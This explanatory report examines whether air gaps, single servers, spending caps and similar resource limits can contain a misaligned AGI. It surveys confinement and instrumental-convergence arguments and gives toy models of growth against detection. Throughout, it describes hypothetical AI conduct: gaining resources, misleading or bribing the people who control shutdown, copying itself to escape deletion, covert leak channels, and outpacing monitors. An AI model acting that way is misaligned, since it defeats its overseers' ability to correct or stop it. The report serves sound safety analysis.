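# Why air gaps, single servers and other resource limits are a weak safeguard against AGI accidents

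## What resource limits are and what they are meant to prevent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can reason and act across most tasks, as capable adults and groups of adults can. Many researchers worry that such a system could cause an AGI accident, meaning a catastrophe that its builders did not intend. The cause would typically be misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its developers did not mean to give it. One common proposal is for developers to set resource limits, which cap the resources the AGI has or can reach without changing its aims.

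The simplest proposal is to run the AGI on one server, give it no means of exercising power, and switch it off if anything goes wrong. In Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave denying it internet access and robotic arms as examples of such limits. The science writer Brian Clegg had more faith in the off switch. In a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in the online reading guide *Superintelligence 13*, Clegg doubted that Bostrom had thought enough about cutting the power by hand, "if necessary by shutting down the power station".

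Resource limits have several advantages as a safeguard. An AGI would need means as well as motive to cause a catastrophe, and one with no money, no followers and no control over other machines seems to lack the means. A limit that works will also work whatever the AGI's aims are, including aims nobody thought to test for. In *Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) looked at the problem as specialists in requirements engineering, the discipline of stating what a system must and must not do. They judged that existing theory and practice would most likely be enough to specify restrictions on what an AI can do, but that specifying what it should want would be much harder. Someone still has to build a system that meets the requirements, but it is easier to check whether a network cable is plugged in than to check an AI's aims.

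### Four resources and the limits on them

A resource is anything an agent can use to reach many different aims. Money is the obvious example, since it can buy train tickets, legal advice or server time. Trust is people's readiness to act on what an agent tells them without checking, as when a patient takes the pills a pharmacist hands over. Compute is computing hardware and time on it, such as a graphics processor rented for a weekend. Power is authority or control over people, institutions or machines, such as a head teacher's authority to close a school for snow.

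People who want to keep an AGI short of these things usually propose some mixture of the following.

| Limit | What the developers do | What it mainly restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Leave no network connection between the computer and the outside world | Compute on other machines, and contact with people who might offer money or trust |
| Sandbox | Run the AI in a restricted software environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside | Power over other programs and machines |
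| Single server | Install the AI on one computer and no more | Compute |
| Spending cap | Fix the most it can spend | Money |
| Narrow permissions | Open only the files, accounts and tools that a task needs | Power over machines |
| Withheld authority | Let it advise, and leave decisions and signatures to people | Power over people and institutions |

These limits overlap in practice. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) uses "confinement" for any restricted environment that keeps an AI's actions from directly affecting the outside world, and includes strict control over the information that crosses the boundary.

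The table has no separate row for trust. Developers can withhold money and machines because they own them, but anyone listening to the AI can decide to trust it without asking permission. An air gap limits the AI's audience to the people in the room. Developers can also restrict what the AI may tell those people, but then they lose some of the answers they built it to give.

### Having, wanting and doing

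Resource limits guard against a misbehaving AI in the way that keeping little cash in the drawer guards a bank against a dishonest teller. The bank can also try to hire honest people and point a camera at the counter. Honest hiring corresponds to alignment, the attempt to give an AI the aims its developers intend, and the camera corresponds to monitoring. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, distinguish resource limits, which restrict what an AI can do, from alignment, which restricts what it wants to do. Monitoring does neither by itself, but it shows people when to step in.

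Much of the confusion about resource limits comes from the off switch, which looks like a limit but takes no resources away from the AI until somebody presses it. Nobody will press it before noticing that something is wrong, so the switch can be no better than the monitoring behind it. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* accordingly treats confinement and switch-off mechanisms as separate solutions.

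*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents a well-known impossibility proof that, despite the title, also concerns monitoring more than limits. It calls a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever there is reason to predict harm and permits them otherwise. This requires a checker that can tell, for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm people. If such a checker existed, it could be applied to a new program that runs any program T on a given input and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T finishes, so the checker's answer would also show whether T finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine this for every program, so no perfect checker exists.

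The result is sound but narrow. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that a checker with a small error rate remains possible. The proof also does not apply to a policy that needs no verdict from a checker, such as keeping the machine off every network regardless of what it is about to do.

### What an AI is given and what it can acquire

Developers can easily limit the resources they give an AI, because they decide how many processors to install and how much money to put in its account, and they can inspect both. Any resources the AI acquires later also depend on other people and other machines. Similarly, a new employee starts with a desk, a salary and a probationary contract, but ten years later may have savings, the confidence of the firm's clients and a department to run.

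Conversion means using one resource to gain more of it or of another. For example, an agent that rents servers converts money into compute. The researcher Steven Byrnes, among others, rejects the single-server proposal because a capable AGI could convert a few resources into many. A defender can answer that good limits also prevent conversion, since an AGI with no network access can't earn money from customers or rent servers. Hardly anyone disputes that an AGI would struggle to cause a catastrophe if it never had any resources beyond one server, but people disagree about whether limiting its initial resources would stop it from gaining more.

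### From Lampson to Bostrom

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes an early version of this problem. A customer runs someone else's program, such as one that calculates taxes. The customer must give the program confidential data, but fears that it will pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem.

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as a file left where the owner can read it. Less obviously, the program can encode data in the amount of the bill that the owner has to receive for the service. It can also vary how heavily it loads the computer, so that a second program running at the same time picks up a message from the changes in speed. Lampson sorted the routes into storage, legitimate channels like the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information.

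Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would block every route. Lampson named this total isolation and judged it "quite impractical", because even routine operating system services can leak information. The alternative was for the customer to dictate everything the program puts into the bill and the covert channels, while the operating system enforces those terms, slowing the program down if necessary. If enforcement was too burdensome, the customer could accept a limit on how much leaks. Lampson thought such a trustworthy operating system was possible, though there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of any complexity.

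The comparison with AGI is imperfect. Lampson's program had an owner outside to receive the leaked data. An AGI may have no such accomplice, which would make its developers' task easier. But an AGI could look for new leaks, while an ordinary program can use only those its author thought of.

Twenty years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that for machines more intelligent than people, "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He was replying to Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, who held that people could keep such machines within rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge imagined a person shut in a house, with a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about 32 seconds of the captors'. Vinge argued that,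 over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely devise some helpful advice that happened to lead to freedom.

This is only an analogy. It assumes a far larger gap in speed than the definition of AGI requires, and it assumes that the captors act on the advice. The second assumption is harder to avoid, because people who never act on anything a machine tells them have little reason to run it. Vinge also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine plainly less able than its unrestricted competitors, so people would go on to build those instead. He was writing about rules inside the machine's mind, but the argument applies equally well to a spending cap or an air gap that slows the work down.

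Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides methods of controlling an AI into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control has four branches, which John Danaher describes in detail in his summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

Boxing lets an AI affect the world only through a restricted channel that its developers have approved. Physical boxing removes devices such as robotic arms. It may also need a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, since a computer could generate them with its own circuits. Informational boxing limits what passes in and out. In the extreme case, the AI can only answer yes or no on a teletype.

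Stunting means limiting an AI to slow hardware, little memory or restricted data. Bostrom saw a dilemma in this, because an AI stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little can overcome its limits. Even narrow data, on peptide chemistry for instance, might allow a highly intelligent system to infer a good deal about the rest of the world.

Tripwires shut the project down when a test or detector finds signs of trouble, such as an attempt to breach the box, a sudden jump in some ability, or a suspicious change in the system's internal processing. Bostrom considered them useful during development and in combination with other methods, but thought developers might lose patience with a tripwire that kept stopping their work.

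Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals. In the most detailed version, the AI values only secret number sequences, called tokens, which its operators release one at a time. The first token provides 99% of all the satisfaction the AI can ever have, the second provides 99% of what then remains, and so on. Suppose defection carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperation carries less than 1%. The extra percentage point of risk lowers the AI's expected satisfaction by about 0.99% of the maximum. Everything after the next token is worth at most 1%, and cooperation will probably secure that too, so a long-term plot is not worth the risk. This reasoning holds only while the AI trusts its operators to keep releasing tokens. According to IEET's summary, an AI that came to doubt them might take dangerous precautions.

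In this report, resource limits are boxing and the hardware side of stunting. They exclude tripwires, which are a form of monitoring, and reward tokens, which work only on an AI that already wants them. Bostrom's other category is motivation selection, and the summary table that Kaindl and Ferdigg reproduce lists four kinds: specifying values or rules directly, building a system with deliberately modest ambitions, specifying values indirectly through a method for finding them, and starting from a system that already has good motives and raising its intelligence.

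Bostrom regards capability control only as a supplement to motivation selection. In the *Popular Science* interview, excerpted by the news site Hot Air (2015), he said that limits could help in the early stages of building a superintelligence, but that nobody should expect to keep the genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports general agreement that such methods are temporary measures at best. Both claims are about superintelligence, and the 2020 paper deliberately assumes the worst case, a machine that keeps improving itself. The claims may not apply to an AGI that roughly matches capable people.

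Temporary limits can still be useful. *Superintelligence 13* compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which gives people time to find better solutions, and adds that a restricted AI might do enough useful work to help people reach a safer position. Used this way, limits would be part of defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

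### One server and one operator

Suppose a company builds an AGI and takes the proposal seriously. It installs the system on a single server in a locked room, with no network connection. One operator types requests, reads the answers and carries them out of the room. Only the operator can spend the project's budget of $5,000 a month, which goes to whatever the AGI reports the work requires. The AGI has no accounts, no staff and no authority to make decisions, and the operator can cut the power at the wall. Suppose also that the AGI is misaligned and nobody at the company knows.

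On the first day, the AGI has very few resources: one machine, a small sum of money that someone else handles, the goodwill of one person, and no authority. But the company wants useful work, and this month it has asked for a cheaper manufacturing process and a repair to its warehouse software. If the repair is good, the company will install it on machines outside the room, and the operator will have a reason to check the next answer less closely. The company could prevent both by using nothing the AGI produces, but as Alfonseca and colleagues describe, the most secure arrangement may leave an AI useless, which defeats the purpose of building it.

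## The argument that few resources can become many

Byrnes answers a version of the company's plan in a list of common objections to worrying about AGI. The objection is that an accident could cause human extinction only if people deliberately gave the AGI levers of power, such as nuclear codes or control over social media, and that developers can refuse to do that. Byrnes replies that few resources can become many, because intelligent agents can earn money, legally or not, and gain people's trust, whether or not they deserve it. They can also get access to other computers by buying server time or hacking. Byrnes thinks this access is especially important, because an AGI could run a copy of itself on a second machine and so survive the loss of the first. Byrnes would still impose the limits as an additional layer of protection.

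The reply takes only a few sentences and leaves several assumptions unstated. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The AGI has an aim that more resources would serve.
2. It has at least one channel to the world.
3. It can convert what it has into more, faster than it loses it.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

If all four are true, the limit on what the AGI starts with does not bound what it ends up with.

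The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. Take the company with one server, one operator and $5,000 a month. If its AGI cares only about finishing the warehouse repair, and one server is enough for that, it has no reason to look for another. If nothing it produces reaches a person or another machine, it can't earn money or trust. If every $500 it talks the operator into spending brings in only $400, its resources shrink. And if the operator notices some odd invoices in the second week and cuts the power before the AGI has copied itself anywhere, its resources stop growing.

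The $5,000 budget and the single server are not part of any of the four premises. If the budget were cut to $500, the AGI would have to gain more resources, but that alone would not make any premise false. To refute the argument, a resource limit must also close the channel, prevent conversion, or give people time to notice and react, and any one of these is enough.

The conclusion is also fairly weak. An AGI that turned $5,000 into $50,000 and then ran out of customers would have exceeded its starting limit without endangering anyone. A catastrophe requires the growth to continue much further and the AGI to do something terrible with the proceeds.

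### Why an AGI might want more

The usual reason to think an AGI would have a use for more resources is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems would probably show certain "basic drives" unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom (2012) developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things that would improve their chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations. Continued existence is one example, because an agent that still exists next year can keep working on its goal. Compute is another, because a system for designing bridges and one for predicting the weather could both use a second server.

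Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Few people have an urge to fill out a tax return, but most have a reason to, since failing to file causes trouble that interferes with their other goals.

He paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, making an AGI more intelligent won't automatically give it aims that people would approve of, and may only make it better at recognising how money can be useful.

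Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of part of this. Their agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy fixes what the agent does in each state. An optimal policy collects the most reward over time, where each step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state *s* is then roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

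POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V*(*s*, γ) is the total reward that an optimal policy collects starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the definition subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense includes money, compute and authority, since all three help an agent reach a range of goals.

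Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

The theorem concerns which actions are optimal, and it works by swapping rewards between states. If an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being off, there are many ways to assign ten different rewards to those states, one per state. The off state gets the highest reward in a tenth of these assignments. In the rest, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does better by staying on. More generally, Turner and colleagues show that if one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many reward assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

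The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely and that have the right symmetries. Real AI systems are rarely optimal, and most real tasks hide some information. The theorem is also about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not accumulating resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would tend to accumulate resources if they valued the distant future almost as much as the present. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

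They even give an example in which seeking power is a mistake for most reward functions. A longer path can lead to any of three end states, while a more direct path can lead to only two of them. The longer path has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But for two thirds of reward functions, the best end state is one of the two on the direct path, so taking the longer path only delays reaching it.

### From useful to dangerous

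The philosophical criticism also centres on detours. Bostrom infers from the usefulness of resources that agents will probably pursue them, and Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and might well fail. Similarly, an AGI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

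To see how much of the thesis holds, Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly selected desires and asks which choices those desires would tend to favour. Gallow finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, though either might keep more choices open in a particular decision. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the bias towards keeping present desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

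Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power might be useful to a wide range of agents from the claims that they might pursue it and that they might pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad would find money useful but also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even if it were possible to get away with it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a nation-state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

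Thorstad also has objections to the theorem, one of which uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does nothing but count sheep. By the theorem's way of counting, most reward functions would favour going there, so the designers would have an easy fix for agents that resist shutdown. A defender could answer that any sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, but that would mean the number of available states is not a good guide to what such an agent would do.

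Another objection is that agents don't get their values by having them shuffled among possible outcomes. Thorstad, for example, could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning Thorstad's values among these four outcomes would favour a crime, but that doesn't make Thorstad likely to commit one.

I find no way round this if the theorem is meant as a forecast.

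Reward functions used in training are not chosen at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one, and add only that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad is more hopeful about training. Thorstad told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that such models understand what people mean by their instructions. It is weaker evidence of how they will act, since a model can describe the right thing to do and then do something else while carrying out a task.

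Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of convergence against both Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney treats power as a matter of which outcomes an agent can bring about and with what probabilities. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse by taking it, whatever its goals. Money and compute roughly fit this description because they serve so many purposes, though Tarsney warns that treating them this way involves a good deal of idealisation.

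Most real choices involve trade-offs, so which option gives an agent more power can depend on its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. A second option lets it give any one outcome a 1/2 chance, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth prefers the first option, because it guarantees a good result and the second gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

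Tarsney concludes that convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would be attractive to an agent with almost any goal. It is much less useful for predicting the behavior of agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky.

If an AGI confined to one server tried to take over the world, it would probably fail and lose everything. But it would give up almost nothing by asking its operator for a second server. Gallow's objection depends on how much an agent must give up to acquire resources, so it has less force against steps like this than against becoming a billionaire. A long series of such steps could still take the AGI far past its starting limit.

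People who rely on resource limits already accept that an AGI might be misaligned, since that is why they want the limits. A misaligned AGI wouldn't necessarily seek more resources. Thorstad points out that a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned, and it might have no interest in a second server. But a safeguard has to work against the misaligned AGIs that do seek more, and Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

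### A channel to the world

The company could still try to make the channel too narrow for the AGI to exploit. Suppose it asks the AGI only for mathematical proofs. A simple program inside the room checks each proof, and only the word "valid" or "invalid" leaves the room. Nobody has to trust the AGI, and it is hard to see how the AGI could earn money or win allies through those one-word results.

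This would be much safer than letting the operator read whatever the AGI writes, and for some questions it would be enough. But no simple program can confirm that a new manufacturing process has no hidden drawbacks, so the company's engineers have to read the plan, believe some of it and build something. The company has to widen the channel as it asks for more kinds of work.

Developers may also widen it on purpose. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay on AI risk, says that people could turn an oracle, a system that only answers questions, into an agent without much difficulty.

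### Whether intelligence turns into power

Even with a wide channel to the outside world, an AGI might fail to gain many resources. Many clever people are poor, and cleverness is only one of the things that help a business or political movement grow. An AGI would also face competitors, running costs and bad luck.

Nintil argues that what an AGI can do depends heavily on its surroundings. An AGI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one in seventeenth-century London might not do much better. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the essay quotes, goes further and calls the idea of general intelligence meaningless. He argues that a strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment, so there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He expects better and better gadgets, but no all-powerful mind.

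Pinker is right that no system can be good at everything everywhere, but an AGI seeking more resources would need to be good at getting them only in the present-day world. That world is much more convenient for it than the jungle, because customers can rent compute relatively anonymously and people conduct many of their relationships through screens, where a system with no body can pass for a person.

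A poor reply to the sceptics is that a sufficiently intelligent system will always find a way to turn few resources into many, even if nobody can predict how. This assumes the conclusion. Nintil rejects this reply because people roughly know the laws of physics, know something about societies, and can foresee most of the general steps an AGI would take, such as acquiring resources and protecting itself.

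The essay then concedes several points to sceptics by assuming that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AGI can't greatly improve itself, and that it can't manipulate people any better than the most skilled human con artist. It still finds plenty of risk in a system with fast reactions, an excellent memory and superior planning. However, it assumes that the AGI has an explicitly harmful goal and that nobody has designed it for safety. The essay therefore supports the claim that an AGI could use its intelligence to gain power under present conditions, but says little about how likely it would be to try.

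### Four human precedents

Byrnes supports the argument with the examples of Adolf Hitler and the investor Warren Buffett, who both started with few resources and gained many. Byrnes uses Joseph Stalin and Hernán Cortés, who led the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, to answer a different objection, that an AGI could win only if it were smarter than all humans combined. Stalin would have lost a fight against everyone else in Russia, and the native population outnumbered Cortés's men by 5,000 to 1, but neither man had to fight everyone at once.

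| Person | What he had at the start | Who or what helped |
|---|---|---|
| Buffett | In 1956, $100 of his own in his first investment partnership, and an expert training | Seven relatives and friends put in $105,000. Insurance companies he bought later gave him premiums to invest |
| Hitler | In 1919, army pay and no political office | The army sent him to observe the small party he later led. Rich patrons supported him, and conservative politicians helped make him chancellor |
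| Stalin | In 1922, the post of general secretary in a party that already ruled the country | Lenin backed his appointment, and other leaders sided with him against Leon Trotsky |
| Cortés | In 1519, about 500 soldiers, with horses and cannon | Tens of thousands of indigenous allies joined him, and smallpox killed many of his opponents |

Stalin is a weak example of starting small, since his party already had an army and a police force. The other three began with less, but all four depended on resources that belonged to other people. This partly supports Byrnes's case, because it shows how far trust and alliances can take someone who owns very little. But cleverness alone was not enough. Cortés benefited from a smallpox epidemic he did not plan, and Hitler's party won few votes before the Depression.

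The four are also a biased sample, since people remember them for succeeding. Two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba took about 110 men to Yucatán. The Maya killed around half of them, and he died of his wounds. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, of whom four eventually reached Mexico. Most people who start an investment partnership or join a fringe party never become rich or powerful either. The precedents show that enormous growth from a small start is possible, but not that it is likely.

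How much this matters depends on the number of attempts. If success is rare, the risk is small when developers run one AGI once. It becomes serious when thousands of companies run similar systems for years, unless failed attempts lead people to tighten their controls.

An AGI would have some advantages over these men. It could copy itself, which Byrnes compares to a virus, and hold many conversations at once. Nintil's scenarios involve a system that can do any cognitive task a living person can, 100 times faster. Buffett took about thirty years to make his first billion, and Hitler took more than thirteen to become chancellor. An AGI might be faster, although customers, courts and factories would still work at their usual speed.

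In other ways an AGI would be worse off. It has no body, and it would need a person or a false identity to open a bank account or sign a lease. Its developers can read its files, test it and run it again from an earlier state. It also has no legal rights. After Hitler's failed putsch in 1923, a court sentenced him to five years in prison, and he served about nine months. Developers who caught an AGI in a comparable attempt could delete it the same day, though they might not if it were their most profitable product.

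### Whether anyone would stop it

The best reason to doubt that an AGI would get far is that its developers could delete it. It would have to start while it was weakest, on a machine they control, and probably while they were still watching it closely, so one suspicious operator could delete it.

Byrnes answers that people may not know they are in a contest. In the company's case, the early steps would look like good work. The warehouse repair succeeds, the AGI asks for a second server to handle the extra demand, and the operator approves it because the business case is sound. An AGI could also mislead, bribe or win over whoever controls the switch. The outcome then depends on how fast its resources grow compared with how often someone carefully checks what it is doing.

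Other AGIs might help with the search, but Byrnes has two doubts about this. First, if nobody has solved the problem of controlling an AGI's motives, there may be a period with no trustworthy AGIs. Second, a misaligned AGI could steal, lie and start conflicts, while well-behaved ones would avoid such tactics and would have to coordinate with people who disagree among themselves. These are real advantages for the misaligned AGI, but defenders could own most of the world's compute at the outset and work openly with the police, banks and the companies that run data centres.

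An AGI that escaped notice would still have a reason for restraint, because for some time only human industry could supply the electricity and new chips it needed. Byrnes accepts that wiping out humanity under those conditions would be "a murder-suicide" rather than a way to gain power, and so would be unlikely to happen by accident. But Byrnes expects the dependence to end eventually, perhaps within years rather than decades, and thinks an AGI might entrench itself irreversibly before then. It could do so by making itself useful to the people who run the power stations, without damaging any of the stations.

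## How much a small start matters

A little algebra shows how much an AGI's starting resources affect its chance of growing large before anyone stops it. The numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured how fast a runaway AGI would grow or how soon people would notice. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, defends simple models of this kind by comparing them to epidemic curves and bank stress tests, which also reduce a complicated system to a few variables.

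### Steady growth and steady watching

Suppose the AGI starts with resources R₀, counted in dollars for simplicity, and reinvests whatever it gains. Its growth is then proportional to what it already has. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, with the example of an animal population, that this kind of growth is exponential:

R(t) = R₀ × e^(gt)

Here t is time and g is the growth rate. If the AGI needs an amount R* to cause a catastrophe, it will get there after a time

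T = ln(R*/R₀) / g

Meanwhile, people have a constant chance h per unit of time of catching the AGI and shutting it down for good. The chance that they fail to do so for the whole of T is e^(−hT). Substituting the formula for T gives the AGI's chance of success:

(R₀/R*)^(h/g)

Suppose the company with one server and one operator cuts the AGI's starting money from $5,000 to $5. The AGI needs about ten more doublings to make up for this thousand-fold cut. That delays it by about ten months if it doubles its money every month, or about ten weeks if it doubles its money every week.

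A one-month doubling time is arbitrary, but it very roughly matches the growth in the Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional scenario that branches off *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the number of escaped AIs rises from about 100,000 in November 2026 to about a million in early 2027.

The effect of the extra ten months depends on h/g, the detection rate divided by the growth rate. The table assumes the AGI needs $5 billion.

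| h/g | Chance that someone catches it during one doubling | Chance of success from $5,000 | Chance of success from $5 | The cut multiplies its chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 87% | 81% | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 25% | 13% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

In the top row, the limit does little except delay the catastrophe. In the bottom row, it makes the AGI a thousand times less likely to succeed, but the AGI was almost certain to fail anyway. The limit prevents the most catastrophes between these extremes, when people monitor the AGI well enough to have a fair chance of catching it in the extra ten months, but not so well that they would have caught it without the extra time.

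The company could instead raise the detection rate by half or slow the AGI's growth by a third. With a $5 billion target, either change would lower the AGI's chance of success by exactly as much as the thousand-fold cut. Similarly, *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) notes that in models of computer viruses, containment depends on how quickly responders act compared with the rate of new infections.

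The company won't know which row of the table applies. Suppose it thinks h/g is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1. The AGI's overall chance of success is then about 44% if it starts with $5,000 and 41% if it starts with $5. Nearly all the risk comes from the 0.01 case, where hardly anyone is noticing anything and the limit helps least.

Frequent checks don't guarantee a high detection rate. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, OpenAI has a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of completion. Suppose the company running the AGI had a similar monitor, and the AGI finished one session a day. If each review had a 1% chance of exposing the AGI, h/g would be about 0.43, and the thousand-fold cut would multiply the AGI's chance of success by 0.05. With a 0.1% chance per review, the cut would multiply it by 0.74. The monitor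 would also cover only the company's own sessions, not what a copy of the AGI did on someone else's server.

The company could also use the ten months for other things, such as building better monitors. *Bending the Curve* (2026), which applies epidemiology to ransomware, similarly finds that a longer delay between a machine's infection and the moment it can infect others leaves more room to intervene early. But the company doesn't know that its AGI is misaligned, so it has no particular reason to use the time well.

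### When bigger is easier to spot

A constant detection rate is unrealistic if large operations are easier to notice than small ones. An AGI with $50 might go unnoticed for years, while one with $50 million would have suppliers, tax problems and rivals that could draw attention to it.

The second model therefore makes the detection rate proportional to the AGI's resources, so that it equals cR for some constant c. Adding up this rate over the whole period of growth gives (c/g)(R* − R₀), and the AGI's chance of success is

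e^(−(c/g)(R* − R₀))

R₀ now hardly matters, because it is tiny compared with R*. If c is set so that the AGI has a 37% chance of growing from $5,000 to $5 billion, its chance of growing from $5 to $5 billion is the same to within about one part in a million.

This happens because almost all the AGI's risk of being caught comes late. Half of it comes in the last doubling, from $2.5 billion to $5 billion. Growth up to $5 million carries only about a 0.1% chance that anyone catches it. Starting with $5 adds ten doublings at the beginning, when nobody would have noticed.

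The limit still delays the AGI by ten months, but the AGI is no more likely to fail during that time. Slowing its growth works much better. If the AGI took two months to double its resources instead of one, it would spend twice as long at every size, and its chance of success would fall from 37% to 14%.

### Bad luck and repeated attempts

Both models so far assume smooth growth, which overstates the prospects of an AGI that starts with very little. A business with one customer can fail because that customer leaves, and this kind of bad luck is more dangerous to an AGI that starts small.

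The classic model of this is gambler's ruin. Suppose the AGI makes a series of even-money bets of one unit each and wins 55% of them. Let r be its chance of eventually going broke if it starts with one unit. It loses the first bet 45% of the time and goes broke at once. Otherwise it has two units, and to go broke it must lose first one and then the other, each with chance r. So

r = 0.45 + 0.55r²

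The solutions are 1 and 0.45/0.55, and the second is correct when the odds favour the gambler. In general, a gambler who wins each bet with probability p, loses with probability q, and starts with i units goes broke with probability (q/p)^i if p is greater than q. The AGI therefore goes broke 82% of the time if it starts with one unit, 37% with five and 13% with ten. Columbia University's lecture notes *Gambler's Ruin Problem* give the matching example of a $10 share that moves by $1 a day, rises 55% of the time, and has an 86% chance of never falling to zero.

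Here a small start is a real protection, most of all against an AGI with only a slight advantage. An AGI that wins half its bets or fewer will eventually go broke however much it starts with. But if it wins 60% of its bets and starts with ten units, its chance of going broke is only 2%.

A budget cut also helps only if the AGI can't make its bets smaller. If each bet must be $500, cutting the budget from $5,000 to $500 leaves enough for one bet instead of ten. But if the AGI can find equally good bets of $50, it can still make ten. A limit works best when useful steps have a high minimum price.

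The protection disappears when many AGIs make the attempt. The chance that ten AGIs with one unit each all go broke is about 0.82 to the tenth power, or about 13%, the same as for a single AGI with ten units. This chance depends on the total amount staked across all attempts, so copies or repeated deployments can undo the limit. If a hundred companies each ran one such AGI, the chance that all of them went broke would be about two in a billion.

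This assumes the attempts are independent. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster. In the extreme case, all ten copies would make the same mistake and fail together 82% of the time. For real copies, the chance that all ten fail is probably between 13% and 82%.

New unauthorised copies can sustain a population even if every lineage eventually dies out. Cadotte considers a population of authorised coding agents in which a few copies start reproducing outside the authorised environment. Monitors remove the unauthorised copies fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so no lineage lasts. For example, if each copy leaves 0.8 successors on average and the authorised agents produce ten new unauthorised copies per generation, the unauthorised population settles at about 50.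 If the authorised population keeps growing and produces more unauthorised copies every generation, the expected number of unauthorised copies can grow without bound.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a model of AI systems that help to build new AI. The model tracks the share of their work that is uncooperative, meaning that it makes future systems harder to oversee and tends to produce more such work. In the central case, this share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. Changing the initial share alone does not change where it settles, because cooperative systems keep producing some uncooperative work by accident. Halving that accidental production, or tripling the monitoring effort, brings the share below 10%.

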